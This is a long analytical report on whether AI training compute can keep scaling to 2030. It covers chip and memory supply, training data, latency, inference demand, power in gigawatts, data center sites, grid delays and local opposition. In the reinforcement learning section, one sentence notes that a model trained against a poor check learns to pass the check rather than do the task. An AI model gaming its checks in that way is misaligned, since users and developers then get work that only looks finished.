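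Chipmakers are now building much faster. TSMC has nearly 20 factories in progress and plans to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometer chips in 2027. Its packaging capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. The article also describes new sources of delay. TSMC waits up to eight months for some equipment, and Nvidia's Rubin chips may take seven times as long to test as H100-generation chips.

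Chip production doesn't have to grow as fast as compute, because each chip also gets faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the improvement at about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading machines and the performance per chip had each grown 1.6-fold a year, which together increased total performance about 2.5-fold a year. If chips keep improving at that rate, a 123-fold increase in physical compute would require about 19 times as many chips, or 2.1-fold growth every year. TSMC's target for 2027 is to expand packaging at about that rate, but it would have to do the same again in 2028, 2029 and 2030.

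Memory makers would have to grow even faster, because each new chip uses more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), up from 141 in the older H200. A gigabyte of HBM also takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. Chips may not keep improving 1.6-fold a year. Part of the past gain came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, and the common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to reduce precision further.

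On this evidence, growth of 2.5-fold a year looks possible for several more years, but 3.3-fold would need the memory industry to expand in a way it has so far avoided. Growth occasionally looks faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That increase covers only one quarter, during a switch to a stronger chip, so it doesn't establish a trend.

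### The 2024 forecast for chips

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers could supply enough chips by 2030 for a single training run to use 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The estimate excludes chips set aside for competing companies and for inference. The middle figure would allow a training run of 9e29 FLOP, with a range of 1e29 to 5e30.

Two years of sales data make the low end look unlikely. About 13 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year from there, cumulative sales would reach about 2 billion by the end of 2030. A training run using 100 million would then need 5% of all the chips, and one using 400 million would need 20%. If sales growth immediately dropped to 1.6-fold a year, the total would be only about 350 million, so 100 million would be more than a quarter of the world's supply and 20 million would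 be about 6%. The 2024 forecast therefore depends more on whether production keeps compounding than on whether there are shortages.

### Running out of text

Larger models need more training text, and the supply of human writing grows slowly. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by only 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available. After adjusting for quality and repeated use of the same text, Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP.

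The range for compute is much wider than the range for tokens because a developer with more text also trains a larger model. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens (D) for each parameter (N), which makes training compute C

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Doubling the text therefore supports four times the compute. If the largest run at the end of 2026 uses about 5e27 FLOP, a 123-fold increase would bring that to about 6e29, which would require about 1.4 quadrillion tokens. That is within the estimated range, but more than three times its lower end. Many developers also prefer to train a smaller model on more text, because it is cheaper to run. At 80 tokens per parameter, the same compute requires twice as much text.

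In 2024, Epoch AI could only speculate that text written by AI models might add a lot to the supply of training data. Since then, reinforcement learning has made it normal to train models on their own output. The developer gives a model a problem, has it make many attempts, checks which ones succeed, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A model can produce as many attempts as the developer's chips allow. Developers can also use the best attempts as training text for the next model.

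The developer still needs problems and a reliable way to check answers. Checking is easy in mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify a proof or run a test. It is much harder for a legal strategy or an essay, and a model trained against a poor check learns to pass the check rather than to do the task well. The amount of human text is therefore no longer a firm limit on the size of a training run, although it still limits pretraining. The new limit depends on how many checkable tasks developers can create and how much a model's skill at those tasks carries over to others. Developers publish so little about their tasks that outsiders can't usefully estimate either.

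### Why more chips can't always finish a run sooner

Each adjustment of the parameters is one step of training, based on one batch of tokens. The next step has to wait, because it uses the adjusted parameters. There is also an order within each step. Data passes through the layers of the network one after another, and the error signal then passes back through them in reverse. More chips can divide the arithmetic in a layer, but each operation takes time to start and signals take time to travel between chips. Every step therefore has a minimum duration, and

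minimum training time = (training tokens ÷ batch size) × minimum time per step

A hypothetical training run that uses 1 quadrillion tokens in batches of 100 million has 10 million steps. To finish in nine months, it can spend at most 2.3 seconds on each step. If the layers need 5 seconds to pass their signals forward and back, the run will take 19 months, and buying more chips won't shorten it.

The developer can reduce the number of steps by making the batches larger, which works well up to a point called the critical batch size. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how to adjust the parameters, and adding tokens makes the estimate more accurate. Past the critical size, the estimate is already good, and more tokens improve it only slightly. Doubling the batch then no longer halves the number of steps, so much of the extra computing is wasted. Bigger models also usually have more layers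 and need more tokens, which increases both the number of steps and the time per step.

Epoch AI calculated that these delays would cap training runs on 2024 hardware at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. Faster connections, a different network layout between chips, or methods that tolerate larger batches would raise the cap. A developer who spreads a run over several data centers also needs enough bandwidth between them. Epoch AI expected 4 to 20 petabits per second, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

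The table compares the 2024 limits with a run of 5e27 FLOP, roughly where the fivefold trend would be in December 2026.

| Limit in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of 5e27 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 20 to 1,000 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 12 to 40,000 |
| Bandwidth between sites | 3e29 to 2e31 | 60 to 4,000 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 600 to 20,000 |

A 123-fold increase is well below the latency limit and far below the high estimates for chips, data and bandwidth, but above the low ones. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would reach about 3e30 FLOP at the end of 2030, just as latency might begin to limit training.

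Reinforcement learning adds a delay because a model generates each attempt at a task one token at a time. At 35 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 48 minutes, and the developer can't score it until it ends. Developers can run thousands of attempts at once and keep training on the finished ones while waiting for the rest. But as tasks lengthen to hours or days, the model has fewer chances to learn from its latest attempts during a training run of a few months.

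### Customers need the same chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much inference the world's chips could do. The researchers calculated how fast the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of all AI computing capacity, could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. A model can process all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, so its reading speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. When the model writes, the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory for each new token, and memory speed becomes the main limit. The researchers adjusted their calculation to fit 111 real tests on Nvidia chips.

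The chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for prompts of 128,000, which are common when AI agents work on software. This capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand at current prices was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, and available indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold a year.

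The tenfold figure is weak evidence about chips because it counts tokens from small and large models alike, and a token from a small model takes far less computing. For some uses, supply has also grown faster than the May estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while plain computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Still, prices point to a real shortage. AI chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and in May CNAS found that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier.

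A developer short of chips has to limit customer use, raise prices, or train smaller models. A company that raises the share of its chips serving customers from half to three-quarters halves its training compute once, which is a small loss compared with the forecast increase of about 123-fold. Revenue from those customers also pays for more chips. Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and inference less clear, since a model generating practice attempts is doing inference as part of its training.

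The leading developers have so far avoided most of the shortage of chips by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers and to other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster.

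If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, their share reaches 80% in about three years. After that, each company's compute can grow only as fast as chip production, unless it takes chips from the other. The fivefold annual growth in compute for training runs could therefore last until about 2029 and then slow sharply, even if chip factories stay on schedule.

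## How many gigawatts would it take?

A chip needs electricity for as long as it runs, so a forecast of physical compute is also a forecast of power demand. The conversion takes four numbers:

power = total FLOP ÷ (run length × FLOP per joule) × overhead

The run length is in seconds. A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second, so FLOP per joule is the same as FLOP per second per watt. The formula uses the rate that chips achieve in practice, not the one on the specification sheet. The overhead covers everything else in the building, including ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

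Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B took 4e25 FLOP over 72 days (6.2 million seconds), or 6.4e18 FLOP per second. Each of Meta's H100 chips averaged about 4e14 FLOP per second at a rated draw of 700 watts, which comes to 5.7e11 FLOP per joule. Dividing the run's FLOP per second by FLOP per joule gives 11 megawatts (MW, or millions of watts) for the chips alone. Including the rest of the data center raises the draw to 1,700 watts per chip, 2.4 times the chip's rated draw, and the total to 27 MW.

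Servers account for much of the overhead. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organization, says a common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Cooling and other building equipment typically add another 10% to 30%. The best operators have little left to save there. Google reports an average of 10%, so even eliminating that load would cut its power use by only about 9%.

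Spreading the same computation over a longer run reduces the power needed but not the energy used. If Meta had used 8,000 chips for 144 days, it would have needed half the power and used the same amount of electricity.

### Epoch AI's 2024 calculation

In August 2024, Epoch AI used the Llama run to estimate the power needed for a run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large as the Llama run, so with the same chips and 72 days it would need about 136 GW. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce that figure.

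AI chips had been improving by 1.28-fold a year in FLOP per watt since 2010, which would make them about 4 times as efficient by 2030. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Training runs would keep getting 20% longer each year, so a run in 2030 would last 3 times as long as Meta's, or about seven months. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

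5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times Meta's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

American power plants produced 477 GW on average in 2023, so 6 GW is a little over 1% of the country's output. But the most energy-intensive factories, such as aluminum smelters, draw only around 1 GW, and all American data centers together were using about 20 GW in 2024. The Grand Coulee Dam, the largest power plant in the country, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

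### The 2025 projection for one training run

A year later, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast growth rates instead of a single run:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

With approximate past rates, this gives 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold a year. The power needed for the largest runs actually grew about 2.2-fold a year.

The study assumed that training compute would grow 4.2-fold a year to 2030, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. It assumed that energy efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year, with the higher figure including a switch to 8-bit numbers, and that training runs would lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. The researchers repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and combined them. The median result was 2.6-fold growth in power a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9.

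On this forecast, the largest run would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The trend line starts at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, and growing 2.2-fold or 2.9-fold a year for five years brings it to almost exactly 4 or 16 GW. The range therefore seems to describe the start of 2030. If "by 2030" means the end of that year, another year of growth at the same rates would raise the range to 9 to 48 GW.

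Power is forecast to grow faster than it has in the past, mainly because the researchers expected training runs to lengthen more slowly. A developer who can't train for longer needs to use more chips at once to do the same amount of computing. But the developer might settle for less computing, and then power would grow more slowly than forecast. For this reason, EPRI gives the past 2.2-fold trend as a more conservative alternative. The researchers didn't model whether anyone could supply the power, and they consider the upper end of the range less likely to be achievable.

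Other projections are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates a yearly doubling of power and projects that the leading system will need 9 GW in June 2030. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) projects 10 GW for a training run by the end of the decade. These figures all draw on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

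### Which of the 2024 assumptions have held

Major AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Switching to them was a one-time saving, so a forecast that starts in 2026 can't count it again. The saving may also have been less than twofold in practice, because lower precision can make training less effective or leave chips idle more of the time, according to EPRI.

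The assumption about chips was probably too cautious. The 1.28-fold rate came from a wide selection of chips, and the ones AI companies buy have improved faster. EPRI found a rate of 1.4-fold a year across nine widely used AI chips, with a range of 1.3 to 1.6 because the sample was so small. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured whole systems, including cooling, and found that FLOP per watt improved 1.34-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Over six years, efficiency would grow 4.4-fold at the 1.28 rate, 5.8-fold at 1.34 and 7.5-fold at 1.4.

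Newer data fit the faster rates. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year.

Chip efficiency improves in jumps, when a new generation comes out. Nvidia's B200 draws 1,000 watts, 300 more than the H100, but does 2.27 times as much arithmetic, so it does about 1.6 times as much per watt. The two chips came out two years apart, so efficiency rose by about 27% a year. Physical limits will eventually stop this progress, but probably not this decade. EPRI cites an estimate that today's type of processor could still become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient, and even a 50-fold gain would take about ten years if efficiency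 improved by 50% a year.

The assumption about run length is harder to check because developers rarely announce when a training run starts. xAI may have trained Grok 3 for around 120 days in late 2024, and the longest run EPRI lists is 180 days. If runs lengthen by 15% a year from 100 days in 2025, they will last about 200 days in 2030, close to the seven months Epoch AI assumed.

Compute has grown faster than the fourfold a year assumed in the 2024 calculation. At Epoch AI's newer estimate of fivefold a year, the largest run would reach 2e29 FLOP in the first half of 2029 and about 3e30 FLOP by the end of 2030. The 2024 calculation gave 6 GW for a 2e29 FLOP run, so on the same assumptions the 2030 run, which is 15 times as large, would need about 90 GW. No published projection for a single run comes near that. Either the fivefold trend will slow before 2030, or chips will have to improve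 much faster than they have so far.

### From one run to all AI computing

The largest training run uses only a small part of the world's AI chips. Developers also run experiments, train smaller models and serve customers, and several companies train large models at the same time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of the power for AI.

The latest detailed estimate for all AI computing is about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying the number of each type of chip sold by its rated power, then multiplying the total by 2.5 to account for everything else in the data center. For comparison, New York State uses about 31 GW at its peak, the Netherlands 19 GW and New Zealand 7 GW. In mid-2026, Ostrovsky still described AI as using tens of gigawatts, without giving a more exact number.

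The 30 GW is the power needed to run every chip sold at full load. Actual use was lower, since some chips hadn't been installed yet and the others didn't always run at full load. The overhead is also uncertain. *AI Chip Sales* says a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, and a multiplier of 2 would lower the total to 24 GW.

The gap between capacity and actual use is large across the whole industry. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* put their total capacity at 120 GW. The people who build power lines have to plan for peak demand, while fuel use and emissions depend on the average.

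In 2025, EPRI projected total AI power use in several ways. The computing power of Nvidia chips in use was growing 2.3-fold a year, which after a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency meant 64% annual growth in power use. Spending by the largest cloud companies suggested 40%, because chips were improving about as fast per watt as per dollar, so power use would grow about as fast as spending. (RAND, another research organization, used 70%.) These rates gave 100 to 140 GW worldwide by 2030. If spending grew only 5% a year, as one forecast predicted, the total would be 60 GW.

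All of those projections start from 10 GW in 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated 30 GW for the end of that year. The later figure is higher partly because of growth during the year and partly because it includes every chip sold and uses a higher overhead. Starting from 30 GW, the same growth rates would give much higher totals.

### The power behind a 10,000-fold increase

The power that all AI computing would need for a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute depends on how much of the increase comes from algorithms. If energy efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, each watt does 3.2 times as much computing after four years, so power has to grow by the increase in physical compute divided by 3.2. The table applies this to the 30 GW of late 2025. The figures are this report's own calculations and don't account for whether anyone could build the power plants.

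| Algorithmic gain a year | Growth in physical compute | Growth in power | AI power after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625-fold | 194-fold | 5,800 GW |
| 3 | 123-fold | 38-fold | 1,150 GW |
| 4 | 39-fold | 12-fold | 360 GW |
| 6 | 8-fold | 2.4-fold | 72 GW |

The lowest total is a little more than twice New York State's peak demand, or enough to power about 72 million American homes. The 360 GW in the next row up is three times the average power use of all American industry in 2025.

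If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues used for their forecast, AI would need 1,150 GW. All the power plants in the United States have a combined capacity of about 1,300 GW. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, AI would need 5,800 GW, which is more than the whole world uses. (The IEA expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of global demand, which puts average world demand at about 3,600 GW.) At that rate, and with chips improving at their usual pace, a 10,000-fold increase in four years is out of the question.

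In the row for a fourfold gain in algorithms, physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales. If the total stock of chips grew at that rate too, AI would need 360 GW by the end of 2029, several times what EPRI projected for 2030. A threefold gain in algorithms would require physical compute to grow faster, which would take even more power.

Uncertainty about algorithms affects the power estimate far more than uncertainty about chips. Raising the annual algorithmic gain from twofold to sixfold cuts the power needed by a factor of 81. The 90% interval for annual energy efficiency gains, 1.25 to 1.43, changes it by a factor of only 1.7. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that interval implies a need for about 890 to 1,500 GW. Even at the low end, AI would need most of America's generating capacity.

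The starting date also matters, because four years from the end of 2025 is the end of 2029. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold in 2026 while efficiency improved 1.34-fold, AI would need about 56 GW at the end of that year. A 10,000-fold increase from December 2026 to December 2030 would then take nearly twice the power shown in each row of the table, or about 2,100 GW if algorithms improve threefold a year.

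Most planners will find it more useful to start with the available power and work out how much effective compute it allows. According to Tom's Hardware, the IEA expects data centers to add another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. Adding that 90 GW to Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW would bring AI's total to 120 GW. With four years of chip improvements, that would support about 13 times the physical compute of late 2025. Effective compute would grow about 200-fold if algorithms improved twofold a year, 1,000-fold if they improved threefold, and 17,000-fold if they improved sixfold. The sixfold case is doubtful because physical compute would be growing only about 1.9-fold a year, much more slowly than in the years when researchers measured such large gains.

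### What could change the power needed

Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers might double the arithmetic per watt again. If developers could train with 4-bit numbers without making their models worse, the 1,150 GW in the table would fall to about 575 GW. The 1.34-fold trend excludes this gain because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured the trend at a fixed 16-bit precision.

Better use of each chip would help too. Most large training runs achieve only 30% to 40% of their chips' top speed, so developers could gain at most a factor of about 2.5 to 3.3. EPRI found no clear sign that this share has been rising, since larger clusters also spend more time moving data.

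Chips designed for a particular workload can do more of it without doing more arithmetic. One example is the fast growth in capacity for running AI agents, which Li measured in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report on the same research, describes the workload. For each request, a model keeps 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones, so memory speed and size matter as much as arithmetic. On this workload, one Nvidia GB300 can do the work of eight older H200s.

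If such gains continued, inference would need much less power than a FLOP count suggests, but they will probably slow down. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to improve on the GB300 by about 2.2-fold. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed. Each newer chip also draws more power, so the gain per watt is smaller than the gain per chip.

Old chips, by contrast, could raise the power needed. The table assumes that the whole stock becomes 3.2 times as efficient, which requires companies to replace their old chips or add so many new ones that the old ones hardly matter. They would add enough if physical compute grew 123-fold, but not if it grew 8-fold. If companies kept every chip from 2025 running and each year's new chips were 1.34 times as efficient as the previous year's, the 72 GW in the bottom row would become about 115 GW.

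More efficient chips may not reduce power demand. EPRI points out that a developer limited mainly by electricity could use them to train a larger model with the same power, in which case compute would grow faster.

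## Can the power supply and the sites be ready by 2030?

The International Energy Agency expects the world's data center capacity to double to about 240 GW by the end of the decade, with AI accounting for about 90 GW of the increase. Part of this expansion is already under construction. For its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the agency tracked 93 sites built specifically for AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), their capacity had grown tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and would reach about 50 GW on completion.

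The 33 GW still to come at these sites is more than a third of the 90 GW. The rest has to come from smaller sites and from sites that nobody has started. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a company could start building one in 2028 and still open it by the end of 2030.

The IEA's forecast already accounts for shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, which the agency expects to last for years. It lowered its outlook because of them, but it still projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, slightly more than the 950 it projected in April. The agency doesn't expect developers to build everything they have proposed. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, their plans far exceed the peak demand that the grid can currently support.

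### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by IT power, the power for computing hardware alone. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20% to 40% at peak. The figures are estimated from satellite images of cooling equipment or from the number of chips, and about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site | Owner | IT power in November 2026 (MW) | IT power when complete (MW) | Expected completion |
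|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 824 | 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | under 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | under 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | under 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |

New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the most power, although Colossus 2 has more computing capacity. Colossus 2 shows how fast a site can grow. Epoch AI found no working chips there in early September 2025 and the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s six weeks later. By November 2026 the site had the equivalent of 1.5 million.

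If the record for power at one site kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's level, it would reach about 3.6 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Microsoft should finish Fairwater Wisconsin that quarter, at about 2.3 GW. The same trend would put the record above 30 GW at the end of 2030. Meta designed Hyperion for far less, 5 GW at full size, with a first phase of 2 GW by 2030 (Quartz, 2026).

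The record will therefore probably grow more slowly, but total AI power can keep growing if companies build more sites. Thirty to forty sites the size of Fairwater Wisconsin would provide the 90 GW. Stargate, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank's building program, is one attempt to build many at once. In April 2026 it had seven American locations, and only Abilene was running, at about 0.3 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected more than 9 GW across all seven by 2029.

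### What can delay a site

A large data center usually needs a connection to high-voltage power lines, and building one can take longer than building the data center. According to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an Italian article on the IEA outlook, a data center takes two to three years to build, a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long, and a plan to expand the wider grid can take 10 to 15 years. Tom's Hardware reports a larger gap, with transmission work taking three to five times as long as building a large data center.

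A substation also needs transformers, which lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers used to deliver them in 6 to 12 months but now take 24 to 48 months, and up to five years for the largest models. Developers can order transformers before construction starts, so these waits overlap and the slowest item determines the opening date.

A developer who needs a new power line and starts the process in December 2026 might get power between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032. Most of the additional power that AI uses by 2030 will have to come over existing lines or lines under construction, or from plants beside the data centers.

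Before any of this, the grid operator has to study whether its lines and power stations can serve the new customer. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, including wind farms, solar farms and storage as well as data centers.

Requests for grid power are a poor measure of future demand because developers can ask for power in several places and build in only one. In Texas, large customers have requested 474 GW from ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. That is more than five times its record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT sorted the projects in September 2026 for its first group study. It conditionally placed 204 projects totaling 66.4 GW in the top tier and left 373 projects totaling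 302.2 GW out of the study. The top tier alone would still equal almost three-quarters of the state's record demand.

Gas turbines are another bottleneck. Orders have surged, and large turbines can take several years to arrive. Some data center companies have installed jet engines instead, but Tom's Hardware reports that those are scarce too, mainly because of a shortage of turbine blades.

How long permits will take is harder to predict. A site may need local approval to use the land, and state permits for construction and for air pollution from its generators. Texas stopped issuing such permits to data centers for eight weeks in 2026, and New York stopped for up to a year.

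### Generating power at the site

A developer who can't wait for the grid can build a gas plant next to the data center. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists 47 GW of such on-site projects for American data centers. In August 2026, a broader IEA count found about 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to data centers in the United States, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. That is nearly the capacity of all the gas plants in the European Union. It is also 60 GW more than the IEA expects data centers worldwide to add by 2030, so developers will probably never build many of these plants.

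On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. Stargate's budget is $500 billion for a little over 9 GW, or roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, which comes to $10 billion a year when spread over five years. A data center drawing one gigawatt continuously uses 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $0.5 billion at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by only about 5%.

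If the building and chips are ready but have no power, each month of delay wastes more than $0.8 billion of the investment in them. That is more than the extra cost of a year of expensive electricity, so a company in this position has good reason to buy almost any generator it can get.

Power demand at an AI data center can drop and jump back within seconds during training, because thousands of chips work on the same step at once and then pause while they exchange results. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, these swings can be hard for on-site gas plants to handle. Batteries can absorb them by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they start again, but the plant is still needed to generate the power.

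New nuclear plants won't supply much power by 2030. Panorama reports that Google has contracted for 500 MW of small reactors by 2035. Until then, burning more gas on site will increase emissions, and the IEA expects data center emissions to rise 70% by 2030.

### Using less power at the right time

Utilities build their grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most grids have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that agrees to cut its power use during peak hours can sometimes connect without waiting for a new line. The IEA estimates that these flexible connections, together with equipment that lets existing lines carry more power, could allow up to 1,600 GW of the projects now waiting worldwide to connect.

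A site that shut down completely for 88 hours a year would lose 1% of its computing, which is a small loss compared with the gain from opening years earlier. A training run can save its progress and pause, but customers expect answers at any hour, so a site that mostly does inference has to move its work elsewhere or switch to batteries and generators.

Texas now requires some of this flexibility. A 2025 law makes large new customers accept being cut off in an emergency and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Google has voluntarily gone further, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. The company uses batteries to smooth spikes in demand and hired Tyler Norris, the Duke University researcher whose work on spare grid capacity started much of the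 discussion. Amazon and Meta have relied more on large gas plants next to their biggest data centers, though they still buy renewable power.

### Training across several sites

A developer who can't get 5 GW in one place may be able to get 1 GW in each of five places. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. After every step, the sites combine the adjustments they calculated, so all the copies stay identical.

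If the model has 10 trillion parameters and the adjustment to each one takes up 16 bits, each site has to send about 160 terabits after every step. This takes 0.04 seconds at 4 petabits a second, the low end of what Epoch AI expected in 2024 for links between data centers. The signal takes another 0.005 seconds to travel 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber. Neither delay matters much if a step takes two seconds. At 100 terabits a second, the transfer would take 1.6 seconds and could nearly double the length of the run, unless the sites send some results while still calculating others.

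Spreading a training run across several sites divides its electricity demand among several grids but doesn't reduce the total. The developer also has to pay for fiber between the sites and keep them synchronized, since a fault at one can delay the others.

Epoch AI and EPRI projected in 2025 that the largest training run would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The five largest planned sites will have about 9 GW of IT power in total, but five different companies own them. OpenAI is due to use both Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate New Mexico, which will have 4 GW between them. That would be enough for a run at the low end if OpenAI could use both in full. A run at the high end would need several more sites beyond the five largest planned.

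### Local opposition

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). People worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. The IEA has not yet found a clear relationship between data center growth and electricity prices, but it notes that bills can rise when a utility upgrades its grid for a large customer and spreads the cost across all its customers.

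Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition. This was about as much as in all of 2025. In the second quarter, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

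At Stargate's cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, the projects from both quarters would total about 4 GW, which is small next to 90 GW. But developers often leave the chips out of a project's announced value, and in that case the same money represents several times as much power. The totals also combine delayed and cancelled projects, and a company that loses one site may build at another.

Some governments have temporarily stopped new projects. In July 2026, New York's governor signed the first statewide moratorium, which halts permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year. Maine's legislature had passed one in April, but the governor vetoed it. New York's order has little direct effect on the largest AI sites because, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026), their developers had not been choosing the state. In Northern Virginia, a far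 more important market, Loudoun County's board voted in September to pause new data center applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

Texas matters even more because companies want to build so much there. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to stop connecting new data centers until it had audited them. Jacobs reported in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that projects with their own power supply were exempt. In September, Abbott also halted the state environmental permits that data center projects need, including those for gas generators. The state resumed issuing permits on November 16, but National Law Review found no sign by November 28 that the pause on grid connections had ended.

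Abbott had already lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Hinojosa promised during the campaign to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws. The pause could therefore last well into 2027. A year's delay would do little harm to a project planned for 2029, but a project that needs a new transmission line would probably miss 2030.

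### Does power run out before anything else?

Some people expect power to be the first limit because builders can finish a data center in two years, while grids and factories for electrical equipment take much longer to expand. Others expect AI companies to find a way to get the electricity they need because they can afford to pay far more for it than other customers. The cost figures above support the second view, at least for companies with plenty of money.

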